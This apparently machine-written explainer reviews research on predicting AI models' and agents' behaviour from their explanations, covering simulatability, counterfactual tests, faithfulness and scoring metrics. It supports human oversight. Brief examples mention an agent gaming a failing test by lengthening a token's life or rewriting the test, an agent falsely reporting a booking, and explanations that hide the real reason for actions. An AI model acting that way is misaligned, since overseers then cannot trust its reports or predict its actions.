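# Predicting an AI agent's actions from its explanations, and what that shows about safe deployment

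## What it means to predict an agent from its explanation

Simulatability is the degree to which an observer can predict what an AI system will do after reading an explanation of its behaviour. Researchers use it to judge explanations, because a good one should let its reader predict the system's behaviour in new cases. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a language model that is asked whether eagles can fly, answers yes, and explains that all birds can fly. A reader who relies on this explanation would expect the model to say that penguins can fly too. If the model says they can't, its answer is correct, but its explanation has misled the reader about how the model behaves.

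The same exercise works on a system that acts. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* gives the example of a coding assistant asked to find out why a login test fails after an hour of uptime. The assistant writes a short note saying that the retry path never refreshes an expired token, so it is about to edit auth.py to add the refresh. Then it makes the edit. If the test still fails when the assistant runs it again, someone who has read the note has to guess the next move. The assistant might go back into auth.py, since it has already identified the fault there. It might also check the server's clock, lengthen the life of the token so that the test passes for the wrong reason, or rewrite the test. The note gives some support to the first guess and very little to the others.

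### Targets, predictors and runs

The target is the system whose behaviour somebody is trying to predict. The predictor is whoever makes the forecast, either a person or another language model. In the eagle case the target produces one answer and stops. The coding assistant is an agent: it pursues a task by taking a series of actions, usually calls to software tools, and sees the result of each before it chooses the next. One complete attempt at a task, from first action to last, is a run. (In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing such systems, the word is "trial", and a "transcript" is the complete record of one.)

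That guide mentions several things that make an agent harder to predict than a model answering questions. Agents change the files and databases they work on, so an early mistake carries into everything that follows. Their results also vary between runs. An agent might succeed at one task nine times in ten and at another only half the time, and a predictor will be wrong about the second task about half the time, however well the agent explained its earlier attempts. The transcript can also differ from the outcome. For example, a flight-booking agent can write that it has booked the flight when the database holds no reservation. Anyone setting up a prediction test therefore has to decide whether to predict what the agent will write, which actions it will take, or what state it will leave behind.

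Anthropic also counts the model and the software around it as one agent. A predictor who has learned how a model acts with one set of tools may have to start again when a developer gives the same model a different set.

### Kinds of explanation

A self-explanation is the target's own written account of its answer or action. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model produces before it answers or acts, while a post-hoc explanation justifies an answer the model has already given. Language models write in sequence, and each piece of text can depend only on what precedes it, so a post-hoc explanation cannot have shaped the answer. A chain of thought could have, though nothing guarantees that it did.

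The note about auth.py is a stated plan. It gives a reason and names the next action, which anyone can check against the tool call that follows. Anthropic describes such notes as progress updates for the person watching the agent. Its models can skip them, and they write fewer during long chains of tool calls, when an overseer is most likely to lose track of what the agent is doing.

Some explanations come from a system other than the agent. What a commercial product displays as a model's reasoning, for example, may well be a summary. In Claude's case, a different model writes that summary, and no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Progress updates are also summarized before they reach the developer. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, advice for developers who run that company's open-weight models, describes a similar arrangement in ChatGPT, where a summarizer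 model reviews the reasoning and blocks harmful content. If a predictor reads such a summary and guesses wrong, the score alone doesn't show whether the fault lies in the reasoning or in the summary.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

The idea of judging a model by whether people can predict it is older than chatbots. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) described a strict form of simulatability, which requires that a person be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. A short decision rule meets this standard but, as Lipton pointed out, a large enough decision tree does not. Language models are far too large to meet it.

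Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, set a weaker requirement. The person has to get the result right with the help of an explanation, but does not have to retrace the computation. One of the two tests they proposed is forward simulation, in which the person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. The prediction has to match what the model produces, whether or not the model is correct, and people need reminding of this. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, called the model a "robot" and told participants to predict the robot's answer, not give their own.

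In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then reasons about a changed input. Doshi-Velez and Kim mainly had in mind asking people what they would have to change to get a desired output. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) instead edited the inputs and asked people to predict the model's output on the edited version, because this is easier to do at scale than collecting edits that people invent. They say nobody had measured counterfactual simulatability for a machine learning model before. The eagle and penguin test follows their version. In this literature, a "counterfactual" usually means the changed input.

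A target M receives an input x and gives an answer y = M(x) with an explanation e. The tester then changes x to x′. The predictor sees x, y, e and x′ and predicts the target's answer to x′. The prediction is correct if it equals M(x′).

Changing the input also helps because an explanation of a case often gives away the output for that case, which makes forward simulation trivial. For example, LIME, one of the methods that Hase and Bansal tested, fits a simple linear model to the target's outputs around a single input and shows the user a predicted probability, which the user only has to copy. Hase and Bansal therefore tested participants on different cases from the ones explained, even in their forward test. Participants studied 16 examples, predicted the model's output on new inputs, studied the same 16 examples again with explanations added, and predicted again.

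An agent's explanation can completely give away the action being predicted. If a predictor reads that the assistant is about to edit auth.py and then correctly forecasts that edit, this shows only that the agent did what it had just announced. That is worth checking, but it reveals little about how the agent makes decisions. In a counterfactual version, the predictor would forecast what the assistant would have done if the user had forbidden changes to auth.py, or if the retry path had turned out to be fine. To score the forecast, the tester has to return the agent to the same point, change the situation and let it continue, preferably more than once because runs vary so much. Sometimes the changed case arises during the original run, such as when the test fails again after the edit.

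### Simulatability, faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that researchers had often treated as the same. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning that produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg worried about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the model reasoned. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may leave the judge worse off than no explanation.

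Simulatability is different because it concerns what a reader can predict from an explanation. Chen and colleagues separate it from faithfulness with an extreme case in which the explanation is the model's raw weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. The weights are perfectly faithful, since anyone who runs them gets the model's own behaviour, but no person can read them and predict how the model will answer a question about penguins.

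Even in more ordinary circumstances, a plausible explanation can have low simulatability. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered yes and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. The explanation is coherent and factually sound. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but when asked, it answered no. The researchers also had people rate the plausibility of explanations from two OpenAI models, and compared the ratings with how well each explanation predicted behaviour. The correlation was 0.012, which is practically zero. Different raters' plausibility scores correlated with each other at 0.388, so noise in the ratings does not account for the result.

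The models in that study are old, but Hase and Bansal found something similar before the current generation of language models. They had students rate explanations while trying to predict small classifiers, and the ratings did not indicate which explanations helped on counterfactual cases. Students rated a composite of several methods among the best, but it did not clearly improve their predictions. An overseer's sense of understanding an agent is therefore weak evidence that the overseer can predict it.

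It is harder to settle whether prediction can test faithfulness, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, points out that researchers instead use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction as its proxy, on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs.

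In one of their cases, a failed prediction showed that a model's stated principle did not fully explain its choices. They gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car kills four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. The model chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. Then they swapped the genders. A reader would expect the same choice, since the principle has nothing to do with gender, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions.

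Successful forecasts are weaker evidence that an explanation is true. Jacovi and Goldberg trace tests of this kind to an assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They present it as an assumption the field relies on and leave its merits for later discussion. There is good reason to doubt it, because a false explanation can also lead to correct forecasts. The coding assistant might write that it leaves test files alone because the user asked it to, when in fact its training has made it avoid any file with "test" in the name. Somebody who believes the note will predict the assistant correctly until a test file has a name without "test" in it.

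A wrong forecast is stronger evidence against an explanation's faithfulness than a right one is for it. But a forecast can also be wrong because the target answers inconsistently, and no predictor can reliably forecast such a target. Mayne and colleagues checked this for two of the models they tested and found that inconsistency explained some of the wrong forecasts, but not most.

Hong and Roth set the dispute aside and conclude that even explanations that are not strictly faithful can help people predict an agent's actions. That is enough for many practical purposes, but faithfulness still matters to an overseer who has to rely on the forecasts in situations unlike those in the test.

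### What an overseer wants from a forecast

Doshi-Velez and Kim argued in 2017 that nobody can fully test a system's safety on a complex task, because nobody can list every scenario in which it may fail. An overseer who has seen an agent handle some situations therefore has to make a decision about the rest. An explanation helps if it lets the overseer extend the test results to sound predictions about untested situations.

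*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) is written with auditors in mind, who want to know in advance when a model will comply with a request, when it will refuse, and when it may misbehave under attack. The paper opens with an example in which a model's explanation did not predict its behavior. When asked how it handles requests that encourage discrimination, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, wrote that it would not respond to requests that invoke stereotypes. But when a user asked it for an argument that non-western thinkers should be ignored, it complied.

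Someone who runs a prediction test on an agent may be asking several questions at once, and each needs a separate answer. One is whether the predictor can forecast the agent's behaviour at all. Chen and colleagues measure this accuracy as the share of predictable counterfactuals on which the forecast matches what the model does.

A predictor can forecast an agent's actions correctly without using its explanation. Most coding agents probably read the error message after a test fails, and a predictor who has watched a few of them will forecast that without looking at the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found something similar when language models predicted the outputs of text classifiers. The predictors could score well by classifying the text themselves, and adding explanations changed their forecasts only a little. To measure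 what the explanation contributes, a tester has to collect forecasts both with and without it, as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) and Hase and Bansal's experiment with students did.

An agent can be unsafe to deploy even when its explanation lets people predict its actions accurately. Pres and colleagues imagine a model that refuses a prompt if and only if it contains the word "bomb". This model is very easy to predict, but its policy is bad because it would refuse a history student who used the word and help someone with harmful intent who used a synonym. An auditor who knew the rule would at least know where to look for these failures.

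## Choosing test cases, a baseline and a score

To run a prediction test on a single answer, the tester asks the target a question and records its answer and explanation. The tester then picks counterfactuals and collects forecasts of the target's answers to them, first without the explanation and then with it. Finally, the tester runs the target on the counterfactuals and scores the forecasts against its actual answers.

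In one case from Mayne and colleagues, GPT-5.2 was asked whether an employee was likely to leave her company soon. She was between 31 and 40, held an entry-level sales job, earned less than $3,000 a month and had been there for two years at most. GPT-5.2 answered yes and cited her short time at the company as the strongest risk. The employee in the counterfactual was the same except that she had a postgraduate degree instead of a bachelor's and had been at the company for three to five years. Five language models read the explanation, and all five correctly predicted that GPT-5.2 would answer no for the counterfactual.

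The predictor P makes two forecasts of the target's answer to x′:

- without the explanation: P(x, y, x′)
- with the explanation: P(x, y, e, x′)

The two forecasts should differ only in e. This is easy to arrange with a language model, which can make each forecast in a new conversation with no memory of the other, but human forecasters remember the first round. In their counterfactual test, Hase and Bansal gave participants the same 16 or 32 inputs in both rounds and attributed any improvement to the explanations, but seeing the same case a second time might also have helped a little. The target also needs a new conversation when it answers x′. If it could see its earlier answer and explanation, it might stay consistent with them, and the forecasts would look better than they should.

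### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues let the predictor decline to forecast. They write h(x′) for the answer the predictor infers from the explanation, and h(x′) = ⊥ if the predictor can't infer one. Annotators disagreed about when this happens. For example, one model explained that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live for about 20 years and humans for about 80. Some annotators thought this was enough to forecast the model's answer on whether turtles can outlive sharks, since the model would presumably compare lifespans again. Others thought it wasn't, because the explanation doesn't give lifespans for turtles or sharks.

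The researchers treated this as a question of logical entailment. A counterfactual counts only if the original question, answer and explanation together entail an answer to it. Readers may fill gaps with common sense, but they must follow any claim in the explanation, even a false one. If the explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks, the reader should predict that the model will answer that pigs can use chopsticks, because pigs are omnivores. If the explanation is only that omnivores can eat meat, the chopsticks question is left out of the test.

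Let S be the set of counterfactuals that remain. Simulation precision is the reader's accuracy on them:

precision = (1/|S|) × Σ 1[h(x′) = M(x′)], summed over every x′ in S

The term in the sum is 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they don't. If an explanation lets a reader predict the answer to six of ten counterfactuals, and five of those predictions are right, precision is 5/6, or 83%. The other four counterfactuals are left out of the calculation.

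This means that an explanation can have perfect precision if it settles one trivial question and nothing else. Chen and colleagues therefore added simulation generality, which measures how varied the settled counterfactuals are:

generality = 1 − the average of α(x′, x″) over all pairs of different counterfactuals in S

Here α is one of three measures of how similar two questions are. The simplest divides the number of words that two questions share by the number of distinct words across both, ignoring very common words. "Can penguins fly?" and "Can ostriches fly?" share one word out of three, so their similarity is 1/3, and an explanation that settles only these two questions has a generality of 2/3. The other two measures compare sequences of words and numerical representations of whole sentences. The same set of questions had a generality of 73% by word sequences and 30% by sentence representations,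 so generality is only useful for comparing explanations under the same measure.

Precision also doesn't measure the share of counterfactuals for which the explanation implied an answer. For yes-or-no questions in this study, that share was 53% to 59%, depending on which models wrote the counterfactuals. A tester should report it alongside precision.

In their 2023 experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Chen and colleagues found an average precision of about 80% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of factual reasoning. Precision was 89% on a second task, in which the models chose the more helpful of two replies to a post. Whether a model explained itself before or after answering made no clear difference. Precision was unrelated to plausibility or generality, so an explanation that applies to many kinds of question isn't more reliable than a narrower one.

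They also tested whether precision can detect a bad explanation. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and made it defend the answer it had not chosen. Precision was 38.2%, compared with 83.4% for the model's normal explanations of the same questions. That is worse than chance, presumably because the model still answered related questions as it normally would while readers expected the reverse. Precision can therefore detect an explanation that argues against the model's own answer, but the experiment doesn't show whether a normal explanation is better than none, because every reader was given an explanation.

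### What the predictor could forecast anyway

A precision of 80% may be weak evidence that the explanations work, because the models in that study answered 76% of the original StrategyQA questions correctly. If they were about as accurate on the counterfactuals, a reader who knew the facts and ignored the explanations would have predicted about 76% of their answers. On the second task, the models' accuracy was only 67%, so knowing the right answer would not have been enough to reach the 89% precision. But readers also saw which reply the model had preferred the first time, and the study didn't measure how well they could have predicted its choices from that alone.

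Hong and Roth asked 28 volunteers to forecast GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions before showing them GPT-4's explanations. The follow-ups came in seven sets of 100 questions. Language models wrote three of the sets freely, and the other four came from specific edits to the original questions. For example, "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?", and a question about whether the king of France visited Berlin becomes one about what would happen if France had a president instead.

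| Source of the follow-up questions | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Assumption reversed | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Supporting facts added | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Key term replaced | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Quantifier changed | 0.82 | 0.84 |

In the last row, people predicted GPT-4's answers correctly 84% of the time with its explanations and 82% without them, often by assuming that GPT-4 would give the same answer again. The 0.84 alone therefore doesn't show that the explanations made GPT-4 predictable. A difference of two points here is two questions, which is too small for ranking the seven sets by gain. The differences in accuracy between sets are far larger, and they come from the questions.

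The measured gain also depends on what the predictor sees in the baseline. Mayne and colleagues normally show it the original question and the target's answer, and withhold only the explanation. With the six Qwen 3 models as targets, they also tried a baseline that showed only the counterfactual question. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, then had the largest gain, although its explanations had helped predictors least in the main experiment. It chooses the same option for almost every case in a dataset, so a predictor learns a lot from seeing a single answer. A gain over this baseline therefore includes the value of seeing the answer as well as the value of the explanation.

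The opposite mistake is to withhold from the predictor something that the target could see. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, the targets answer questions about a Wikipedia passage, and the predictor forecasts their answers to other questions about the same passage. But the prompts printed in the paper don't give the predictor the passage, so an explanation that quotes it can help just by supplying missing text. In one case, the predictor first guessed that an Office of Eastern Medicine was founded in 1890. Then it read in the target's reasoning that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and it correctly forecast that the target would call the question unanswerable.

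Two controls in the same paper show roughly how much this matters. When the target was Llama-3-8B, the sentence that had most influenced Llama's answer raised the predictor's accuracy by 16.9 points, and a randomly chosen sentence raised it by 4.5. Llama's chain of thought raised accuracy by 24.0 points when the predictor forecast Llama's own answers, and by an average of 18.2 points when it forecast other models' answers. So most of the benefit probably came from information about the passage that would help in predicting any model. To avoid this, the tester should show the predictor everything the target sees, in both conditions.

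### Explanations that contain the answer

A baseline isn't enough in a forward test if the explanation reveals the answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured how often that happens. They trained a small language model as the predictor and counted an answer as leaked if the model could name it from the explanation alone, without seeing the question. By this measure, explanations written by people leaked the answer about 85% of the time for a set of commonsense questions, and about 97% of the time for a set in which the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

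Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as a flaw in an explanation. It is hard to explain why tired marathon runners might suffer from exhaustion without using a word like "exhausted". But if the predictor only has to copy that word, its success doesn't show whether the rest of the explanation was any use. Their solution was to split the cases by whether the explanation leaks, work out the gain over a question-only baseline in each group, and give the two groups equal weight:

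leakage-adjusted score = ½ × (gain on leaking cases + gain on non-leaking cases)

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 explanations leak. Accuracy rises from 80% to 100% on those 900 and falls from 80% to 70% on the other 100. The overall gain is 17 points, but the adjusted score is 5 because it gives the two groups equal weight.

This adjustment can turn an apparently good result into a bad one. With one model's explanations, the predictor was right 93.7% of the time on the sentence task, but the adjusted score was −15.8 points. Explanations that didn't leak the answer tended to mislead the predictor. A weakness of the method is that half the score can depend on very few cases. If 97% of explanations leak the answer, the other 3% count as much as the 97%.

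Asking people to rate the explanations doesn't solve the problem, because crowd workers' ratings had little relation to the adjusted score. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation revealed the answer.

Counterfactual tests avoid most of this, but a similar problem arises if the target's answer rarely changes between x and x′, because a predictor can then do well by repeating y. A tester can check for this by scoring a predictor that always answers y.

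Predictors can be biased towards forecasting that the target's answer will stay the same or that it will change. Hong and Roth's language-model predictors were prone to repeat the target's first answer. Where that answer was factually wrong, GPT-4's explanations reduced the repetition by 20 to 30 percentage points on the model-written questions. Mayne and colleagues' predictors tended to forecast too much change. When the target's answer stayed the same, they wrongly forecast a different one in 17% to 39% of cases without the explanation and in 12% to 20% with it. Some of the measured gain therefore comes from correcting a predictor's biases, and another predictor given the same explanations might gain less.

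### Gain and normalized gain

The basic score is the simulatability gain, and Mayne and colleagues divide it by the largest gain that was possible:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

NSG = gain / (1 − accuracy without the explanation)

Suppose predictors forecast 70% of the counterfactuals correctly without the explanation and 79% with it. The gain is 0.79 − 0.70 = 0.09. The largest possible gain was 1 − 0.70 = 0.30, so the normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. An NSG of 0 means the explanation made no difference overall, and a negative NSG means it made forecasts worse. Mayne and colleagues describe an NSG of 1 as perfectly faithful, although a false explanation could also score 1.

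Both scores are net figures. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, explanations that Llama-3-8B wrote after answering had a gain of 3.2 points over 1,204 cases. They corrected 90 forecasts and spoiled 51. Llama's chain of thought corrected 332 and spoiled 43. An overseer needs to know about the spoiled forecasts, because in those cases someone would have been better off not reading the explanation.

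Normalizing makes tests with different baselines easier to compare, but the score becomes very noisy when the baseline is high. On 100 counterfactuals, one more correct forecast raises NSG by 0.20 if the baseline is 95% and by 0.03 if it is 70%.

NSG can also mislead an overseer who has to rely on the forecasts. An explanation that raises accuracy from 50% to 75% has an NSG of 0.50, while one that raises it from 90% to 92% has an NSG of 0.20, even though the overseer can predict the second system much better. Studies that report NSG should therefore also report accuracy with and without the explanation.

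To score a forecast, the tester must be able to tell whether it matches the target's output, which is easy for yes-or-no answers. For short written answers, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* uses two scores, one that requires an exact match and one that gives partial credit for shared words. Neither would work for something like a summary, because if a model explains that it considers names important, many different summaries would fit that explanation. Chen and colleagues suggest mixing the target's real output with fakes and asking the predictor to pick it out. The fakes would have to leave out the names, or the explanation wouldn't help the predictor choose.

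### The limit set by the target's randomness

The formula for NSG assumes that a perfect predictor would be right every time, which is impossible if the target answers inconsistently. When the target answers yes with probability p, the best strategy is to predict the more likely answer, which is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. If a target answers consistently on 80% of the counterfactuals and splits 65 to 35 on each of the rest, the highest accuracy any predictor can expect is 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.65 = 0.93.

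In the example above, this cap reduces the largest possible gain from 0.30 to 0.93 − 0.70 = 0.23. The explanation produced a gain of 0.09, which is 39% of that maximum.

Mayne and colleagues estimated the cap for two open-weight models. They ran each model many times on every counterfactual and calculated the NSG of an oracle that always predicted the model's most common answer. For Qwen3-32B, the oracle's NSG was 77.8% and the measured NSG was 35.6%, or 46% of the cap. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%, or 38% of the cap. The two models' measured NSGs are almost identical, but Qwen's explanations score higher relative to the cap because its answers are less consistent, which lowers its cap.

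A tester who reruns the target only a few times will set the cap too high. If a target answers yes or no completely at random, the most common answer in three runs will make up 75% of the answers on average, although the true cap is 50%. One remedy is to find the most common answer in one batch of runs and check how often it appears in another.

Randomness also creates a problem that the cap doesn't solve. In a dilemma where both options led to five deaths, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had picked one arbitrarily. This explanation might be honest, but a predictor could only guess from it, so it would earn no credit under NSG. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't judge such a case. To do so, a tester would have to run GPT-5.2 repeatedly and compare the spread of its answers with the spread the predictor expects.

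### Choosing the counterfactuals

The crudest way to make a counterfactual is to insert a random word into the input, for instance before a verb or an adjective, and see whether the target's answer changes. Mayne and colleagues object that the word is often unimportant and may make the sentence nonsensical. Even a completely accurate explanation can fail to help predict the effect of such a word.

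Another method has a language model list the concepts in the input, then changes one concept at a time. Matton and colleagues published a version of this method in 2025. When Mayne and colleagues applied it to their own datasets, it produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later, and a company executive who earned less than $3,000 a month. The patient can't exist, and the data contain no such executive, so a target's answers about them are poor evidence of how it handles real people. Changing a single concept also can't show how the target combines several, such as whether it treats a short time at a company as a warning sign only when the pay is low.

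Chen and colleagues asked language models to read each explanation and write follow-up questions whose answers someone could confidently guess from it. These questions were much more varied than those from Polyjuice, an older tool that edits the original question and ignores the explanation. But annotators found that the explanation determined the answer to about the same share of questions from each method.

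Some questions of this kind test general knowledge more than they test the explanation. Chen and colleagues' prompt for the question-writing models includes a worked example about whether a bee hummingbird could balance a scale with a pea on it. The answer is no, because the bird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1. The follow-up question is whether a pea could balance a scale with a dollar bill on it. The expected answer is yes, because a bill also weighs about 1 gram, but the explanation doesn't mention a bill's weight. A target that believes a bill weighs half a gram will answer no, and the forecast will be wrong even though the target compared the weights as it said it would.

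Mayne and colleagues cite this case as a reason to keep counterfactuals close to the original. Chen and colleagues knew about the problem but decided that readers should rely on ordinary human knowledge, because finding out what the target believes for every question would take too long. This is reasonable for measuring how well people can predict the target, since its odd beliefs will mislead them in practice too. It is less reasonable for judging the explanation, where the tester could ask the target separately what a dollar bill weighs and set aside the questions on which its beliefs differ from the predictor's.

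Reusing existing questions as test cases avoids incoherent ones, but the questions may be irrelevant to the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* picks each follow-up at random from the other questions about the same passage. In one pair, the first question is what the Islamic State proclaimed itself to be in 2015, and the follow-up is what type of group it is. Even a faithful explanation of the first answer hardly helps to predict the second.

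For their main experiment, Mayne and colleagues drew most of their counterfactuals from tables of records about patients, employees, bank customers and so on. They sorted numbers such as age into ranges, then paired each record with others that differed from it in one or two features. These combinations already occur in the data, so the method doesn't create impossible ones. The researchers also kept a mix of true outcomes among each record's counterfactuals.

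Neighbouring records have the fewest faults of these methods, but the score depends on how near the neighbours are. When Mayne and colleagues raised the maximum number of differing features from one to three and then to five, NSG for Qwen3-32B fell each time. A tester could therefore get a better score from the same explanations by choosing closer cases. The method also needs a table of similar cases, which most chatbot requests don't come with. For a set of questions about social stereotypes, the researchers went back to having a language model write the counterfactuals and told it to keep them possible. Neighbours of ordinary records are also mostly ordinary, so they are unlikely to include the rare input on which a model behaves badly.

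Hong and Roth consider a test set more informative when explanations make more difference to predictions on it. But a tester who tries seven sets and keeps the one with the largest gain will overstate how much the explanations help. In Hong and Roth's experiments, the best set also depended on the predictor. Replacing a key term usually produced the largest gains with the weaker language model, while changing quantifiers was among the best choices with the stronger one. It is safer to fix the set before collecting any forecasts. Chen and colleagues leave it to the model's users or developers to decide which counterfactuals they care about. A hospital might choose cases resembling its own patients, with some changes that should alter the diagnosis and some that should not.

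## How much current models' explanations improve prediction

In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) compared four kinds of explanation and found that none reliably improved predictions over having no explanation. They wrote yes-or-no questions on twelve topics, including hiring, moral dilemmas and power seeking. The questions had no correct answer, so a predictor couldn't score well just by knowing the facts. GPT-4 predicted the answers of two small open-weight models, Flan-Alpaca and Vicuna. Before each prediction, it received ten similar questions with the target model's answers. In the explanation conditions, it also received an explanation of each of those ten answers, but not of the answer it had to predict, since that could have given the answer away.

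GPT-4's forecasts were probabilities. If y is the target's probability of answering yes and ỹ is the forecast, the error on one question is:

error = y × log(y / ỹ) + (1 − y) × log((1 − y) / (1 − ỹ))

The forecast error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A perfect forecast has an error of zero. With natural logarithms, forecasting a 50% chance of yes for a target that answers yes 70% of the time gives an error of about 0.08.

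GPT-4's average error in predicting Flan-Alpaca's answers was 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 or 0.10 with them. For Vicuna, it was 0.08 without explanations and between 0.08 and 0.10 with them. Of the four kinds of explanation, two listed the words that most influenced the target model, one showed a similar question that the model had answered differently, and one was the model's own written reasoning. Vicuna's reasoning made the predictions slightly worse on average, and it raised the error from 0.12 to 0.27 on questions about situational awareness.

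The explanations probably failed to help because they were poor, not because GPT-4 was bad at using them. When Mills and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the output of a simple formula instead of a language model, a rough description of the formula cut the error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights cut it to 0.16. Ten people who forecast a sample of the original questions also got no clear overall benefit from the explanations. However, both language models in the study were tiny by current standards.

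### Results for 18 newer models

Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved prediction for all 18 models they tested, which came from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They took 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets, which cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and self-driving car dilemmas. Five language models predicted the tested models' answers. The table gives the predictors' average accuracy for ten of the tested models, and its last column gives the share of cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

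| Target | Accuracy without explanation (%) | Accuracy with explanation (%) | Gain (points) | NSG (%) | All five predictors wrong (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 3.8 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 10.3 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8 | 70.1 | 6.3 | 17.5 | 12.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 10.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5 | 79.5 | 10.0 | 32.8 | 8.4 |
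| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 9.6 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0 | 79.5 | 7.5 | 26.8 | 8.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 7.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 7.8 | 30.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 8.1 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

Across all 18 models, the gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points, and NSG, the share of the possible gain that the explanations delivered, ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Gemma 3 4B, which is not in the table, had the highest figure on both. For a tester using similar records, a gain of 8 points would therefore be ordinary, while a gain of 2 points would be lower than any of these. Predictors that had the explanations were still wrong in almost 18% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, the model they predicted best.

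The gain also depends on the predictor. Explanations raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 27B by 11 to 12 points. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash gained only about 5 points, partly because they were already right in 78% to 79% of cases. The two stronger predictors still gained less after normalizing: their NSG works out at 23% to 24%, against 33% to 36% for the three weaker ones. The mix of targets may differ, though, because the stronger predictors' figures appear to rest on about 20,000 forecasts each, against 122,000 for the others. Still, a tester with a strong predictor should probably expect a gain nearer 5 points than 10. Hong and Roth's human volunteers gained at most 6 points.

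NSG varied more between datasets than between most models. Averaged over all the targets, it was 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the self-driving car dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored 33.7% overall but −30.4% on the dilemmas, where its explanations made predictions worse. All four Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models had clearly negative scores on the dilemmas. On an additional set of questions about social stereotypes, NSG was 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. The researchers warn that the datasets differ in too many ways to identify what caused the spread. Still, a model's score on medical records doesn't show whether its explanations of moral choices are useful.

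Bigger models don't reliably explain themselves better. NSG rose at every step in the Qwen 3 family, from 11.0% at 0.6 billion parameters to 35.6% at 32 billion. In the Gemma 3 family, it doubled between 1 and 4 billion parameters, then levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 33.8%, well above the larger Opus 4.5, and Gemini 3 Flash scored above Gemini 3 Pro. Letting Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 reason for longer made little or no difference to their scores.

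The training that comes after a model learns to predict text may matter more. Mayne and colleagues tested versions of Olmo 3, whose developers released copies from each stage of training. NSG stayed flat or fell while the model learned to predict text. It generally rose during the later stages that turn the model into an assistant, and reached 34.3% for the most heavily trained version.

The targets also rated their confidence in each answer as high, medium or low. For Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 models, explanations helped more when the stated confidence was high. For Claude Opus 4.5, for example, the gain was 16.8 points at high confidence and 8.9 at medium. But across all 18 models, high-confidence answers were correct slightly less often than medium-confidence ones (57.3% against 58.1%). Stated confidence may therefore help an overseer decide how far to rely on an explanation, but in these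 tests it did not help in deciding whether to trust the answer.

### Whether a model explains itself better than another model would

An explanation can help a predictor even if it contains nothing specific to the target. For example, any sensible account of why people leave their jobs might remind a predictor what to look for. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced the target's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same question. They used only predictors from outside both families.

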